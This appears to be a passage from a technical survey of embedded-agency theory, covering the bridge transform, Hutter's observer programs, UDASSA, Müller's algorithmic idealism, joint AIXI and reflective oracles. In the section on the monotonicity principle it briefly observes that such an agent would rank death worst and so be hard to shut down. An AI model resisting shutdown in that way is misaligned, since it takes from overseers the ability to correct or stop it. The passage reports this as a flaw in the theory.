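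| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Common to both | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last row lists the smaller number in each column, and these numbers add up to 0.3. With probability 0.3, then, what the lamp does could have nothing to do with the program. With the remaining probability of 0.7, the lamp reveals the program's output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform gives exactly this answer, so the probability that the world does not run the program is at most 0.3.

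The agent applies the same test to its own source code. A history is real if the world runs the agent's program on every stage of it, and a world may contain no copy of the agent, one copy or several. The agent's existence is therefore no longer an axiom. The agent's choices make no difference in a world without it, so a theory that explains how the agent came about influences those choices more than one in which the agent probably doesn't exist.

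To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program's outputs follow that policy on all real histories, then computes the worst expected loss. This requires it to assign no probabilities to its own future behaviour. AIXI assigns none to its actions either, so the split in sense 2 remains, though in a different place. Whereas AIXI supposes that a symbol goes out through a channel, this agent supposes that its program has a certain output wherever in the world it runs, so an exact copy in the same situation does the same thing.

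The loss depends on what programs output and on which of them the world runs, not on percepts. This offers an answer to Soares's problem of designing an agent to make diamond. The designers pick a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and count a history full of diamond as real if the world runs the computations that simulate it. Agents with different sensors can then share the same goal. Kosoy and Appel have not worked out what to do if the chosen physics involves chance.

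The theory includes Cartesian hypotheses as a special case, and each policy keeps its old expected loss as long as the agent cannot simulate itself in situations it is not really in. But the theory cannot score AIXI, because the score depends partly on an agent's source code and AIXI, being incomputable, has none. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can reach any finite score, so none of them is best. AIXI's universal prior also doesn't make it roughly as good as a physicalist agent, because a physicalist prior has to specify the agent's code. A highly intelligent agent's code is long, so a Cartesian agent would give physicalism little weight and need a great deal of data to learn it. An intelligent physicalist agent would likewise be slow to accept dualism.

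### No world worse than none

The bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might always reveal some small detail that depends on the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, a loss that rose when more programs ran would count against every option equally, whether or not those programs were running. The loss can therefore only fall or stay the same as more programs run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

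In an example from Kosoy, an agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. It may prefer either to the other, but having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best, however unpleasant the red room is. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then rank death as the worst possible outcome, which would make the agent hard to shut down. It also can never count extra copies of itself as bad. An agent with wider concerns must rank the destruction of everything it cares about below any other outcome.

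People do seem able to imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also consider the possibilities that the formalism is flawed or that one should simply accept the principle.

In April 2025, Ogren presented a "conservative" bridge transform, based on mathematics by Kosoy, that removes monotonicity by counting a program as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason to think so. The drawback appears in a world with one possible physical state and one program that outputs 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes with certainty that the world doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes with certainty that the world does run it. Learning more should narrow the possibilities, but here it introduces one that the agent had ruled out. Kosoy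 and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody could check this at the time of Ogren's post, which names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. In December 2025, Kosoy held that an agent should rely on its prior about physics, where a single mistake can be irreversible, and reserve learning for mathematics. A proof that such agents learn well would help the theory more than another version of the transform.

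Kosoy and Appel also ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations a world runs. Suppose the agent with the lamp has learned that the program outputs 1. Its hypothesis now contains only the first row of the table, so $\alpha$ has no alternative to include, and the program counts as running for certain even though the lamp has not changed. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent who knows the output is itself a physical thing, so the world now does contain that information, and a second agent who knows this would have to agree. They leave open whether one can turn this reply into a theorem. The reply works best for worlds that contain the agent. Their theory also allows hypotheses that contain no copy of the agent, and for these the transform still treats everything the agent knows about mathematics as something the world has computed.

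## The case that universal induction needs an observer

A program that computes an entire world, including its agents, doesn't by itself predict what any one of them will see. We also have to specify whose data we want. Kosoy and Appel's agent does this by looking for its own source code among the world's computations. Hutter argued in 2010 that every theory of the world needs such a specification, even if nobody in that world acts, because a worthless theory can look perfect without one.

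### Theories of everything and theories of nothing

Hutter's argument begins with the growth of world models. A young child is at the centre of its own world and never has to work out where it is. The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre and makes the child one person among billions. In the heliocentric model the Earth is one planet among several, and modern cosmology makes the Sun one star among about $10^{22}$. Multiverse theories add other universes. For a long time the larger models predicted much better than the smaller ones, and this made up for the new questions they raised, such as why we live on this planet rather than another. Hutter asks what happens if the models keep growing.

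It could end with the set of all computable universes, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a theory of everything. A short program can generate them all by running every program a little at a time. If our universe is computable, it is among them, so the theory describes it perfectly. But we can't use the theory to predict whether it will rain tomorrow, because among the universes that match ours up to today, some have rain tomorrow and others don't.

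Hutter's own example, which he calls a theory of nothing, is cruder. A few lines of code can write the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and join them into one endless string. This string contains every finite string of bits, so it contains a complete digital recording of our universe. If a theory of everything only had to be a short program whose output includes everything that happens, this program would be preferred to any serious physical theory.

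To predict anything from the string, we would have to know our position in it. The film of our universe is a very long binary number, and that number is also its place in the list, so stating the position takes as many bits as writing out the film.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

Hutter's remedy is to count the position as part of the theory. A *complete* theory of everything consists of two programs for a universal machine $U$. The first, $q$, prints a universe $u^q$. The second, $s$, reads that universe and prints what one observer in it sees:

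$$U(q) = u^q, \qquad U(s, u^q) = o^{sq}.$$

The program $s$ contains the observer's location and powers of perception, such as the direction in which a camera points. If $o_{1:t}$ is the observer's actual record up to time $t$, a pair of programs qualifies only if it reproduces that record exactly. Among the pairs that qualify, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length:

$$(q^*, s^*) = \arg\min_{(q,s)} \big\{\ell(q) + \ell(s) \;:\; o^{sq}_{1:t} = o_{1:t}\big\}.$$

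We forecast the observer's future by continuing to run the selected pair. If a theory gets some bits of the record wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections. If a theory involves chance, he adds another $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, where $P$ is the probability the theory assigns to the record.

Suppose that an observer has recorded 1,000 bits. The figures in this table are made up for illustration.

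| Theory | World program | Observer program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary physics | 500 bits | 100 bits | 600 bits |
| All strings | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits |
| All computable universes | 50 bits | 610 bits | 660 bits |

The theory of all strings has by far the shortest world program, but in total it is 420 bits longer than physics and 20 bits longer than a plain copy of the record. The physics pair also computes the next ten bits, which the theory of all strings can't predict. There are 1,024 possible continuations, and the string contains the record followed by each of them at an address of about 1,010 bits, so the rule gives no basis for preferring any.

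Hutter also gives rough figures for the real world. A program for all known physics might take 20,000 bytes, and the shortest one perhaps a tenth of that. Finding the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, if we sort them by age. Another 3 bits select the Earth, and 33 bits select one of seven billion people. A model that doesn't place the observer at the centre of the universe therefore needs about 111 extra bits to locate them, which is tiny compared with what the larger models gained in predictive power. The same accounting applies to the heliocentric model. Its observer program needs a coordinate transformation because astronomers watch the planets from a moving Earth, whereas the geocentric model describes their observations almost directly. The heliocentric model is better if its world program saves more bits than the transformation adds.

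The observer program does much the same job as Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, and the selection rule penalizes its complexity, as Bensinger wanted. However, the rule does little to determine where the world program should end and the observer program begin. The observer program in the table's last row has to pick our universe out of all the computable ones, so it contains all 500 bits of physics plus 10 bits to extract the result. Hutter proves that moving the physics into the observer program in this way is always possible and adds only a constant to the total. The rule still favors ordinary physics, but by a margin that depends on the programming language and doesn't grow with the amount of physics.

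This weakens Hutter's conclusion that the method separates objective knowledge in $q$ from subjective knowledge in $s$. Hutter also suggests that a substantial $q$ in the best pair might count as evidence for an objective reality, but a small fixed margin seems to be weak evidence for that. Records from two observers would better support the division, since both records could share the 500 bits of physics and differ only in the observers' locations. However, Hutter's rule takes only one record at a time.

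Hutter (2018) calls observer localization "necessary and sufficient" for avoiding theories of nothing. It is necessary when one starts with a program for a whole world. The problem does not arise for Solomonoff's predictor, because it takes one observer's stream as given, and the length of a program that prints this stream already covers both describing the world and locating the observer in it.

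### What "subjective" means

Hutter's complete theory is subjective because the record it reproduces belongs to a particular observer, and another observer in the same world would need a different $s$. Choosing between two theories is still not a matter of opinion, because people who disagree can count the same bits and check both theories against the same record once they have agreed on a programming language.

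The observer can be a device without a mind. Hutter uses a video camera as the standard case, to avoid arguments about how to model people. The camera has no special role in quantum mechanics. It films the dial of an instrument, and someone still has to specify its location even if the universe is completely deterministic. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) applies the idea to people and combines it with Orseau and Ring's embedded agents by treating an agent's policy as an encoding of the state of a human brain.

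Hutter also separates localization from anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from our existence as observers. In a common version, anthropic self-sampling, we reason as if we were equally likely to be any of the human observers in the universe, so we have to decide who counts as an observer. Hutter's *universal self-sampling* instead treats all programs as equally likely, including those for places where nothing lives.

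Treating all programs equally favors simple universes. Suppose two universes fit the record so far, and their shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. Anything written after the end of a program has no effect, so if we count all programs of 20 bits, the remaining bits can be anything. This gives $2^{10}$ programs for the first universe and $2^7$ for the second, so the first is eight times as likely. Hutter uses a theorem from algorithmic information theory to show that such padding accounts for nearly the whole count, and concludes that we most likely live in the simplest universe that fits our observations. Although the paper is about location, its proof assumes an observer who sees the entire universe, but the same count should work for pairs of programs.

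Hutter keeps both sides of the subject-object split. He explicitly assumes a world that exists independently of any observer, and an observer who is a computable process within that world.

### Weighting moments of experience

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a related theory that doesn't begin with an objective world. Dai presented it on the Everything List, a mailing list about the idea that all possible worlds exist. The theory is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The cryptographer Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* says it models conscious entities as "informational structures".

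The universal distribution gives each string $x$ the weight

$$m(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

which works like Solomonoff's coin-toss prior, except that the machine must print exactly $x$. Some strings encode an *observer-moment*, meaning everything that someone experiences and remembers at one instant. The self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, according to these weights. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, describes the distribution as the theory's ontology and self-selection as roughly its epistemology.

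A short program can print an observer-moment by simulating a world and then finding the observer in it, so UDASSA counts the lengths of much the same two programs as Hutter's rule. An extra 20 bits in either program makes a moment about a million times less likely. If a world contains 14 billion people instead of 7 billion, it takes 34 bits rather than 33 to pick out one of them. Each person's weight therefore halves, and the world gains no total weight from having more observers.

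Hutter's theory predicts by using the selected programs to continue an observer's growing record. UDASSA gives one weight to a moment in which you see heads and another to a moment in which you see tails, but it doesn't connect either one to the moment before the toss. We could add a rule that compares only later moments that include a memory of the present one, but this rule becomes doubtful if someone copies you now and copies the copy an hour later. UDASSA can weigh all three resulting people, but it gives no probability that you will become any one of them.

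The theory also excludes some worlds by definition. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) credits Dai with the example of a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The universal distribution gives such devices probability zero, so Finney concludes that we shouldn't build a theory of the multiverse on it unless we are certain that halting oracles can't exist. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worries that an AI with this prior could never accept that anything is uncomputable, whatever evidence it saw.

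The usual defence is dominance. The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* explains that the distribution is universal because its disadvantage against any other sampling assumption has a limit that depends only on how complicated that assumption is. This helps against rivals that a program can describe, so it doesn't answer Dai's example, which no program can describe. Dai still regarded the theory as a useful "stepping stone". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai later gave it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance instead of working out which situation it is in. The AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have come up with UDASSA independently in 2011.

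### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller supplies the connection between moments that UDASSA lacks. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts from three postulates:

1. At every moment an observer is in some *observer state*, which a finite string of bits can encode. The state contains all of the observer's present observations and memories, conscious or not.
2. An observer in state $x$ will next be in state $x0$ or $x1$. The chance of each is its algorithmic probability given $x$.
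3. The theory's predictions are the statements that hold for every choice of universal machine.

The algorithmic probability here is Solomonoff's coin-toss prior $M$ with a small change. Because some programs stop printing, $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to less than $M(x)$. Müller ignores the missing part and rescales the rest:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}.$$

These probabilities are chances, not beliefs, so they apply even to an observer that is too simple to expect anything. Müller's example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which has a high probability of experiencing a fall next. The chances depend on the insect's whole state, which may contain signals from its nervous system that indicate the edge.

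The postulates mention no external world. Müller derives one from the following theorem, which holds for every computable probability distribution $\mu$:

$$P\big\{\,P(b \mid x_{1:n}) - \mu(b \mid x_{1:n}) \to 0 \ \text{ for } b = 0, 1\,\big\} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu)}.$$

The observer's experiences will in the long run follow the laws of $\mu$ with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If $\mu$ has a ten-bit description, this is at least 1 in 1,024. The proof uses the fact that if $\mu$ generated the data, the universal forecasts would converge to those of $\mu$ with probability one. So $\mu$ gives probability one to the set of sequences on which the forecasts converge. By dominance, $P$ gives this set at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times that probability.

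Müller gets from a distribution to a world by considering the shortest program that generates $\mu$. This program may do a lot of computation in its memory before it prints another bit of the observer's state. The observer, Alice, can't compute algorithmic probability, but she can try to model this hidden process. If she succeeds, she will call it her external world. A *locator function* extracts her state from the process, as Hutter's observer program extracts a record from a universe. If Alice extrapolates the process backwards, she will find simpler and simpler stages until she reaches the start of the program, which Müller compares to the Big Bang.

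Müller concludes that observers will probably find themselves in a simple, lawful world, but the theorem doesn't quite establish this. With Hutter's guess of 2,000 bytes for the laws of physics, it guarantees our world a chance of at least $2^{-16{,}000}$. Many other worlds are lawful too, but Müller doesn't know whether the chances of ending up in one of them add up to one. A weaker theorem gives some support. It shows that a regularity that a computer program can check for will probably continue once it has held for long enough. The length of time matters because "the last bit is always 1" and "the last bit is 1 until the millionth bit and 0 afterwards" fit the same early data. Simpler regularities become stable sooner.

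A sceptic might say that Müller has assumed the lawfulness from the start, since his second postulate makes experience follow universal induction, which favours short programs. Müller defends the postulate as an extension of a method that already works. Universal induction agrees with physics wherever physics makes predictions, but it also applies where physics makes none. For example, if someone scans your brain and runs several slightly different simulations of it, a complete physical description would list all the copies but would not determine which experience you should expect. This defence is a reason to try the postulate, but it is weaker as an explanation of why the world has laws.

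### Whether two observers share a world

Alice's world may contain something that looks like another observer, Bob. There are then two ways to calculate what Bob will see next. Alice can apply a second locator function to her world, and this gives a third-person probability, $P_{\text{3rd}}$. But Müller's postulates apply to Bob's state directly, and they give a first-person probability, $P_{\text{1st}}$, which is the algorithmic probability again. In ordinary physics the two would be equal as a matter of course. Here it takes a theorem to connect them:

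$$P_{\text{3rd}}(y \mid z_{1:n}) - P_{\text{1st}}(y \mid z_{1:n}) \to 0 \quad \text{with } P_{\text{3rd}}\text{-probability one},$$

where $z_{1:n}$ is Bob's state after $n$ bits and $y$ is what he might see next. So if Alice's physics makes it almost certain that she will see Bob watch the sun rise, then Bob, given a long enough record, is almost certain to see the sun rise. The proof applies Solomonoff's convergence theorem to Bob. It assumes that his record in Alice's world goes on growing forever and never loses anything.

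The probabilities can differ widely while Bob's state is still simple. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that describing Alice's physics and Bob's place in her world takes 600 bits, while Bob's state contains only 50. A program that lists those 50 bits and then continues in some arbitrary way is much shorter than 600 bits, so such programs largely determine what Bob sees next. Once his state contains thousands of bits of irregular detail, listing them takes more bits than describing Alice's world, so her physics largely determines what he sees next. Müller argues for this threshold informally but doesn't prove it.

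When the two probabilities disagree, Müller calls Bob a *probabilistic zombie* for Alice. She may still see him watch the sunrise, but someone in Bob's state would probably experience something else. The pattern in the brain of the Bob she sees is still an observer state, so he isn't devoid of experience.

Müller uses these results to answer the charge of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) points out that the theory has no fundamental observers to count, only states. If the two probabilities agree, what Alice sees of Bob faithfully represents the first-person perspective of some Bob, even while she interacts with him.

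This is less than most people mean by sharing a world, because the theorem matches only chances. Suppose that Alice sees Bob toss a coin and get heads. The theorem can ensure that Bob's own chance of seeing heads was close to one half, but not that he saw heads. Later writers accept this limit. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare it with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different versions of an experimenter see different results and no fundamental record singles out one of them as real.

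### Brains that form by chance

McQueen and Müller's paper is a debate between a philosopher who believes in an external physical world and a physicist who doesn't treat one as fundamental. By then Müller's view was called *algorithmic idealism*, and its main claim was that you are an "unembedded pattern". Müller does not add, as most people who think of the mind as a pattern would, that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place.

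The main argument for dropping it comes from cosmology. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with a complete set of false memories. Some cosmological models predict far more of these *Boltzmann brains* than ordinary ones. Under those models, if you were equally likely to be any brain with your present memories, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain and to dissolve shortly. But your reasons for believing the cosmology would be false memories too, so the argument undermines itself. Some cosmologists have used this to reject models that predict too many Boltzmann brains.

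Müller considers a universe with one ordinary Bob and $10^{90}$ random copies of his brain. In algorithmic idealism, all of them represent the same state, so Bob can't meaningfully ask which one he is. He can still ask what he will experience next, and the number of copies doesn't affect the answer. In the invented figures from the table of theories, a 600-bit description of physics and Bob's location explains his 1,000 bits of memories and predicts an ordinary future. A program that predicts a Boltzmann future has to locate one of the random brains. If it picks fluctuations blindly, its chance of producing Bob's memories is around $2^{-1000}$. If it searches for his memories, it has to contain them, which takes about 1,000 bits. Adding more random brains changes neither figure, so Bob should expect an ordinary future.

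McQueen objects by extending Müller's insect example. If an insect's state includes unconscious signals about the edge of the table, a Boltzmann brain's state may include signals about the chaos around it, for instance from the outer layers of its cortex. The brain's dissolution would then be as predictable as the insect's fall. Müller could exclude such signals from the state, but McQueen thinks this would be an arbitrary way to save the result.

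Müller replies that random fluctuations have almost no correlation between their parts. The vast majority of Boltzmann brains therefore contain no information about their surroundings, consciously or unconsciously, and knowing a brain's whole state wouldn't help to predict the chaos. This seems a good answer for typical Boltzmann brains, which are the ones the cosmological argument counts. But Müller concedes that a more general problem remains. The chances depend on an observer's complete state, but observers know only part of it, and they can't yet use the theory to work out what to expect from that part.

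### Who makes the transition

McQueen's other objection concerns what "you" refers to in the sentence "if you are in state $x$ now, you will be in state $y$ next". McQueen considers two answers, both from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity.

On the first answer, a self is something in addition to its states, and moves from one to another like a soul. We could then count selves, which would undo Müller's reply to the Boltzmann brain argument. Selves would also leave abandoned states behind. Suppose you are talking to a relative who, very improbably, moves into a Boltzmann state while you see nothing unusual. The relative's self has left, and it is unclear whom you are now talking to. On the second answer, a self is just a series of suitably connected states. But physical continuity usually provides the connection, and Müller's states have no location. Their content doesn't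 connect them either, because your present state has several possible successors, including one in which you read the next sentence, one in which you reread this one, and one in which you throw the page away.

Müller accepts neither answer. If someone copies Alice, then copies both copies, and so on for $n$ rounds, the result is $2^n$ conscious people who all remember being Alice, and none has a better claim to be her than the others. The theory still gives Alice a probability of experiencing each outcome. Müller compares this with quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

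Müller admits that the comparison works only in part. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and compare results. The chance of waking up as a particular copy is private, and every copy will report that it woke up as itself. McQueen and Müller agree that the meaning of these probabilities needs more work. The revised *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) withdraws earlier claims about personal identity that didn't follow from the postulates, and calls the view a research programme rather than a settled solution.

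### Observers without an end

Müller's rescaling of Solomonoff's $M$ is a small change, but it gives every observer state a successor, because it removes the missing probability that Meulemans and colleagues read as the chance that the sequence ends. Müller imagines a meteorite that will hit Bob with probability 99% and miss him with probability 1%. Alice will probably see him die. Bob can't experience his own absence, so he must experience something else, and Alice's world is no longer a good guide to what that will be.

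In the present version of the theory, Bob would even keep all his memories, because states only grow. Müller regards that as a defect. An improved version should allow forgetting, and the meteorite might then erase most of Bob's memory, and he would more or less start again. Nobody has formulated that version yet. Forgetting still wouldn't make observers mortal, because the postulates Müller hopes to use give every state a successor.

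The theory also has strange implications for simulated minds. Müller calls a simulation *closed* if it receives no information from outside while it runs. Suppose a closed simulation contains a creature in pain. If the creature's state is still simple, the creature is a probabilistic zombie, and its real chance of suffering may be small. If its state is complex, the simulated world determines its chances, but as a mathematical object, whether or not anyone runs the program. Müller concludes that running the simulation does no harm, just as watching a film about a war doesn't hurt the soldiers in it. Once we send information into the simulation, our choices affect the creature's chances and we become responsible for them. Anyone who can't accept that running a closed simulation is harmless has a reason to doubt the postulates, because that conclusion follows from the claim that a physical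 world can't bring an observer into existence.

Müller's theory goes furthest in removing the objective side of the subject-object split. UDASSA's basic elements are also just strings and their weights, with no separate world, but it still needs a rule about which strings you should take yourself to be. Müller describes ordinary science as Cartesian in its method because it treats physics and the first-person perspective as separate topics. *Law without law* has only the first-person perspective and treats the physical world as a pattern in what that perspective contains.

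The subject that remains makes no choices, because observers passively follow a random walk through their states. Müller treats their actions as free only for practical purposes, within the world that emerges. The subject doesn't need to predict anything either, since the probabilities are chances that apply equally to an insect. It is only the "me" in "What will happen to me next?", a question that McQueen and Müller say the theory treats as irreducible.

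## Whether an agent can be among its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI assigns probabilities to its own actions, but none of its hypotheses correctly describes how it chooses them. It chooses by a calculation over the entire universal mixture, which no program in the mixture can carry out. The convergence theorems assume that one of these programs generated the data, so they don't cover a history that includes joint AIXI's actions. The same problem arises for AIXI in any world that contains a second AIXI. Adding more hypotheses doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the agent's calculation runs over all of them and so becomes harder to compute too.

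### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter placed AIXI on the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale that sorts problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary programs. Four levels matter here:

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computable | Give the value to any precision we ask for | The probabilities of a fair coin |
| Lower semicomputable | Approach the value from below, at an unknown distance | Solomonoff's mixture, and every hypothesis in it |
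| Limit computable | Make guesses that go up and down but eventually settle | The mixture's forecasts |
| Beyond limit computable | Make guesses that may never settle | AIXI with an endless lifetime |

AIXI is in the last row partly because two actions can be equally good. Suppose left and right are both worth exactly 0.5. A program that approximates the two values might get 0.51 and 0.49 at first, then 0.499 and 0.501, then 0.5001 and 0.4999. The approximations converge, but the action that looks better keeps changing, so the program never settles on one. Either action would do, but the program can't determine that they are tied.

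The other reason is that, for an agent with an endless lifetime, Hutter's formula counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. This depends on which programs print forever, and no series of guesses can settle that in general.

Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and by using a value formula that doesn't assume survival. The resulting agent is limit computable. They argue that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no program can approach it. But the environments on AIXI's list are lower semicomputable, which is one level easier to compute, so the repaired agent still isn't on the list.

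### Why a longer list doesn't help

Suppose we give every program access to an oracle, a device that answers some fixed set of yes-or-no questions that programs can't settle for themselves. The list of hypotheses now includes everything that programs can do with the oracle's help. Kusum explains why the list still leaves out its own best predictor for any oracle whose answers are deterministic. That predictor's forecasts can't be computed even with the oracle. A stronger oracle can compute them, but the programs that use it make up a longer list, and the forecasts of that list's best predictor can't be computed even with the stronger oracle.

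Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game who learn by Bayes' rule and respond optimally end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires each player to give some weight to the strategies the others follow. The others are also responding optimally, so the class of strategies that players consider has to contain the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

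*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that contains a best response for any player who believes the opponent's strategy is in the class. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player following a strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever.

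If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains all of its best responses. If the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, a player who has defected may do well to cooperate again and see whether the opponent returns to cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this in the right circumstances, so we would have to add some that do, and then find the best responses to those. The class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive weight.

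In their 2015 talk *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor noted that AIXI's environments can't contain other equally powerful systems, and called this "a pretty fundamental flaw". The real world does contain agents of comparable ability.

### Joint AIXI with hostile actions

Wyeth and Hutter test how much being outside its own hypothesis class harms joint AIXI. They use the simplest environment they can find, which returns each action as the reward. The interleaved history is then a string of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before.

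Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied such strings in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They constructed one by using the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture to choose the free bits and setting each remaining bit equal to the one before it. The mixture never fully learns this repetition. Infinitely often, it gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed number less than one.

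Wyeth and Hutter read the free bits as actions and the repeated bits as rewards. Joint AIXI's mixture gives the rewards, conditional on the actions, a probability equal to the product of its reward forecasts. If the fixed number is 0.9, infinitely many of these forecasts are at most 0.9, so the product shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture over environments always gives the same rewards a probability of at least the copying environment's weight, so joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate it. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either, because the two treat actions so differently that each should sometimes predict better.

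They also have a positive result for a *normalized* version of the mixture, which is rescaled like Müller's so that the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to one. Its forecasts converge to the truth whatever the actions are, as long as the environment is deterministic, never stops and is on AIXI's list.

Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture learns which reward the environment would send, but repeatedly gives too much weight to hypotheses on which nothing more arrives. At one of the bad positions, for example, it might give the right reward a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving a probability of 0.199 that the sequence stops there. Normalizing raises the probability of the right reward to about 0.999.

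Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their normalization result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. Normalizing also does not put the predictor among its own hypotheses, because the normalized mixture is limit computable, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states, but not lower semicomputable.

The negative theorems assume that an adversary picks the actions, so they don't establish that joint AIXI fails. Its own policy may never produce a bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because they could find no useful guarantee about what the policy does, and they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. A bad sequence can't be computable, since the mixture would dominate it and learn it. A computer program that approximates joint AIXI in a computable world would therefore never generate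 one, but this guarantee doesn't extend to joint AIXI itself, which isn't computable.

### A program that contradicts its own forecast

Every deterministic oracle fails because a program can consult it and do the opposite of what it predicts. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which avoid this by giving random answers to some questions.

A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a threshold $p$. The program may itself query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

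Consider a program that queries an oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A standard result in computability theory lets a program refer to its own code. The table lists some possible odds for the oracle's answer and what follows from each.

| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
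| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong, and so is one that always answers no. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer at that value. The same method works at other thresholds. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

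The oracle must pass this test for all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such an oracle exists, but their fixed-point argument doesn't show how to construct one.

The definition also covers programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats the program as if it output 1 with some probability $q$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and answers every question about it consistently with that $q$. This turns each semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

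A program can find $q$ to any precision by repeated halving. If $q$ is one third, the oracle's first three answers place it below 1/2, above 1/4 and below 3/8, and ten answers determine it to within about a thousandth. Solomonoff's forecasts are ratios, which makes them harder to compute than his hypotheses. A program with a reflective oracle can estimate the forecasts directly and then generate data with the same probabilities, so the predictor is now one of the hypotheses.

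MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes agents that use reflective oracles as modelling an environment that may contain other agents "as a non-distinguished part". When these agents play against each other with full knowledge of the game and of each other's programs, they reach a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues applied reflective oracles to Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Their reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can include a world with several reflective AIXIs.

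### From existence to approximation

Proving only that a reflective oracle exists gives little guidance about real programs. Leike and colleagues went further in 2016 by proving that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

The method searches for a reflective oracle in stages. At stage $k$, a candidate oracle answers only the first $k$ questions, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. We can test a candidate in finite time by running the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and looking for contradictions. If a candidate passes, the search extends it to one more question with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, the search backs up and tries another candidate. Since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of extensions never leads to a contradiction. The search may revise an early answer many times, but only finitely many times for any given precision.

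A reflective oracle therefore can't decide which programs halt, even though it answers questions about what programs output. If it could, a program could use it to compute in advance the oracle's answer to a question about that program, and then do the opposite. Because the program would compute the answer instead of querying the oracle for it directly, randomizing the answer wouldn't avoid the contradiction. The oracle's random answers remove just enough information to prevent a program from computing them in advance.

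The result also means that a program can approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that improve the longer it runs. No one has shown this for the original AIXI without allowing a margin of error. Reflective AIXI is thus easier to approximate, even though it adds an incomputable device to the theory. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

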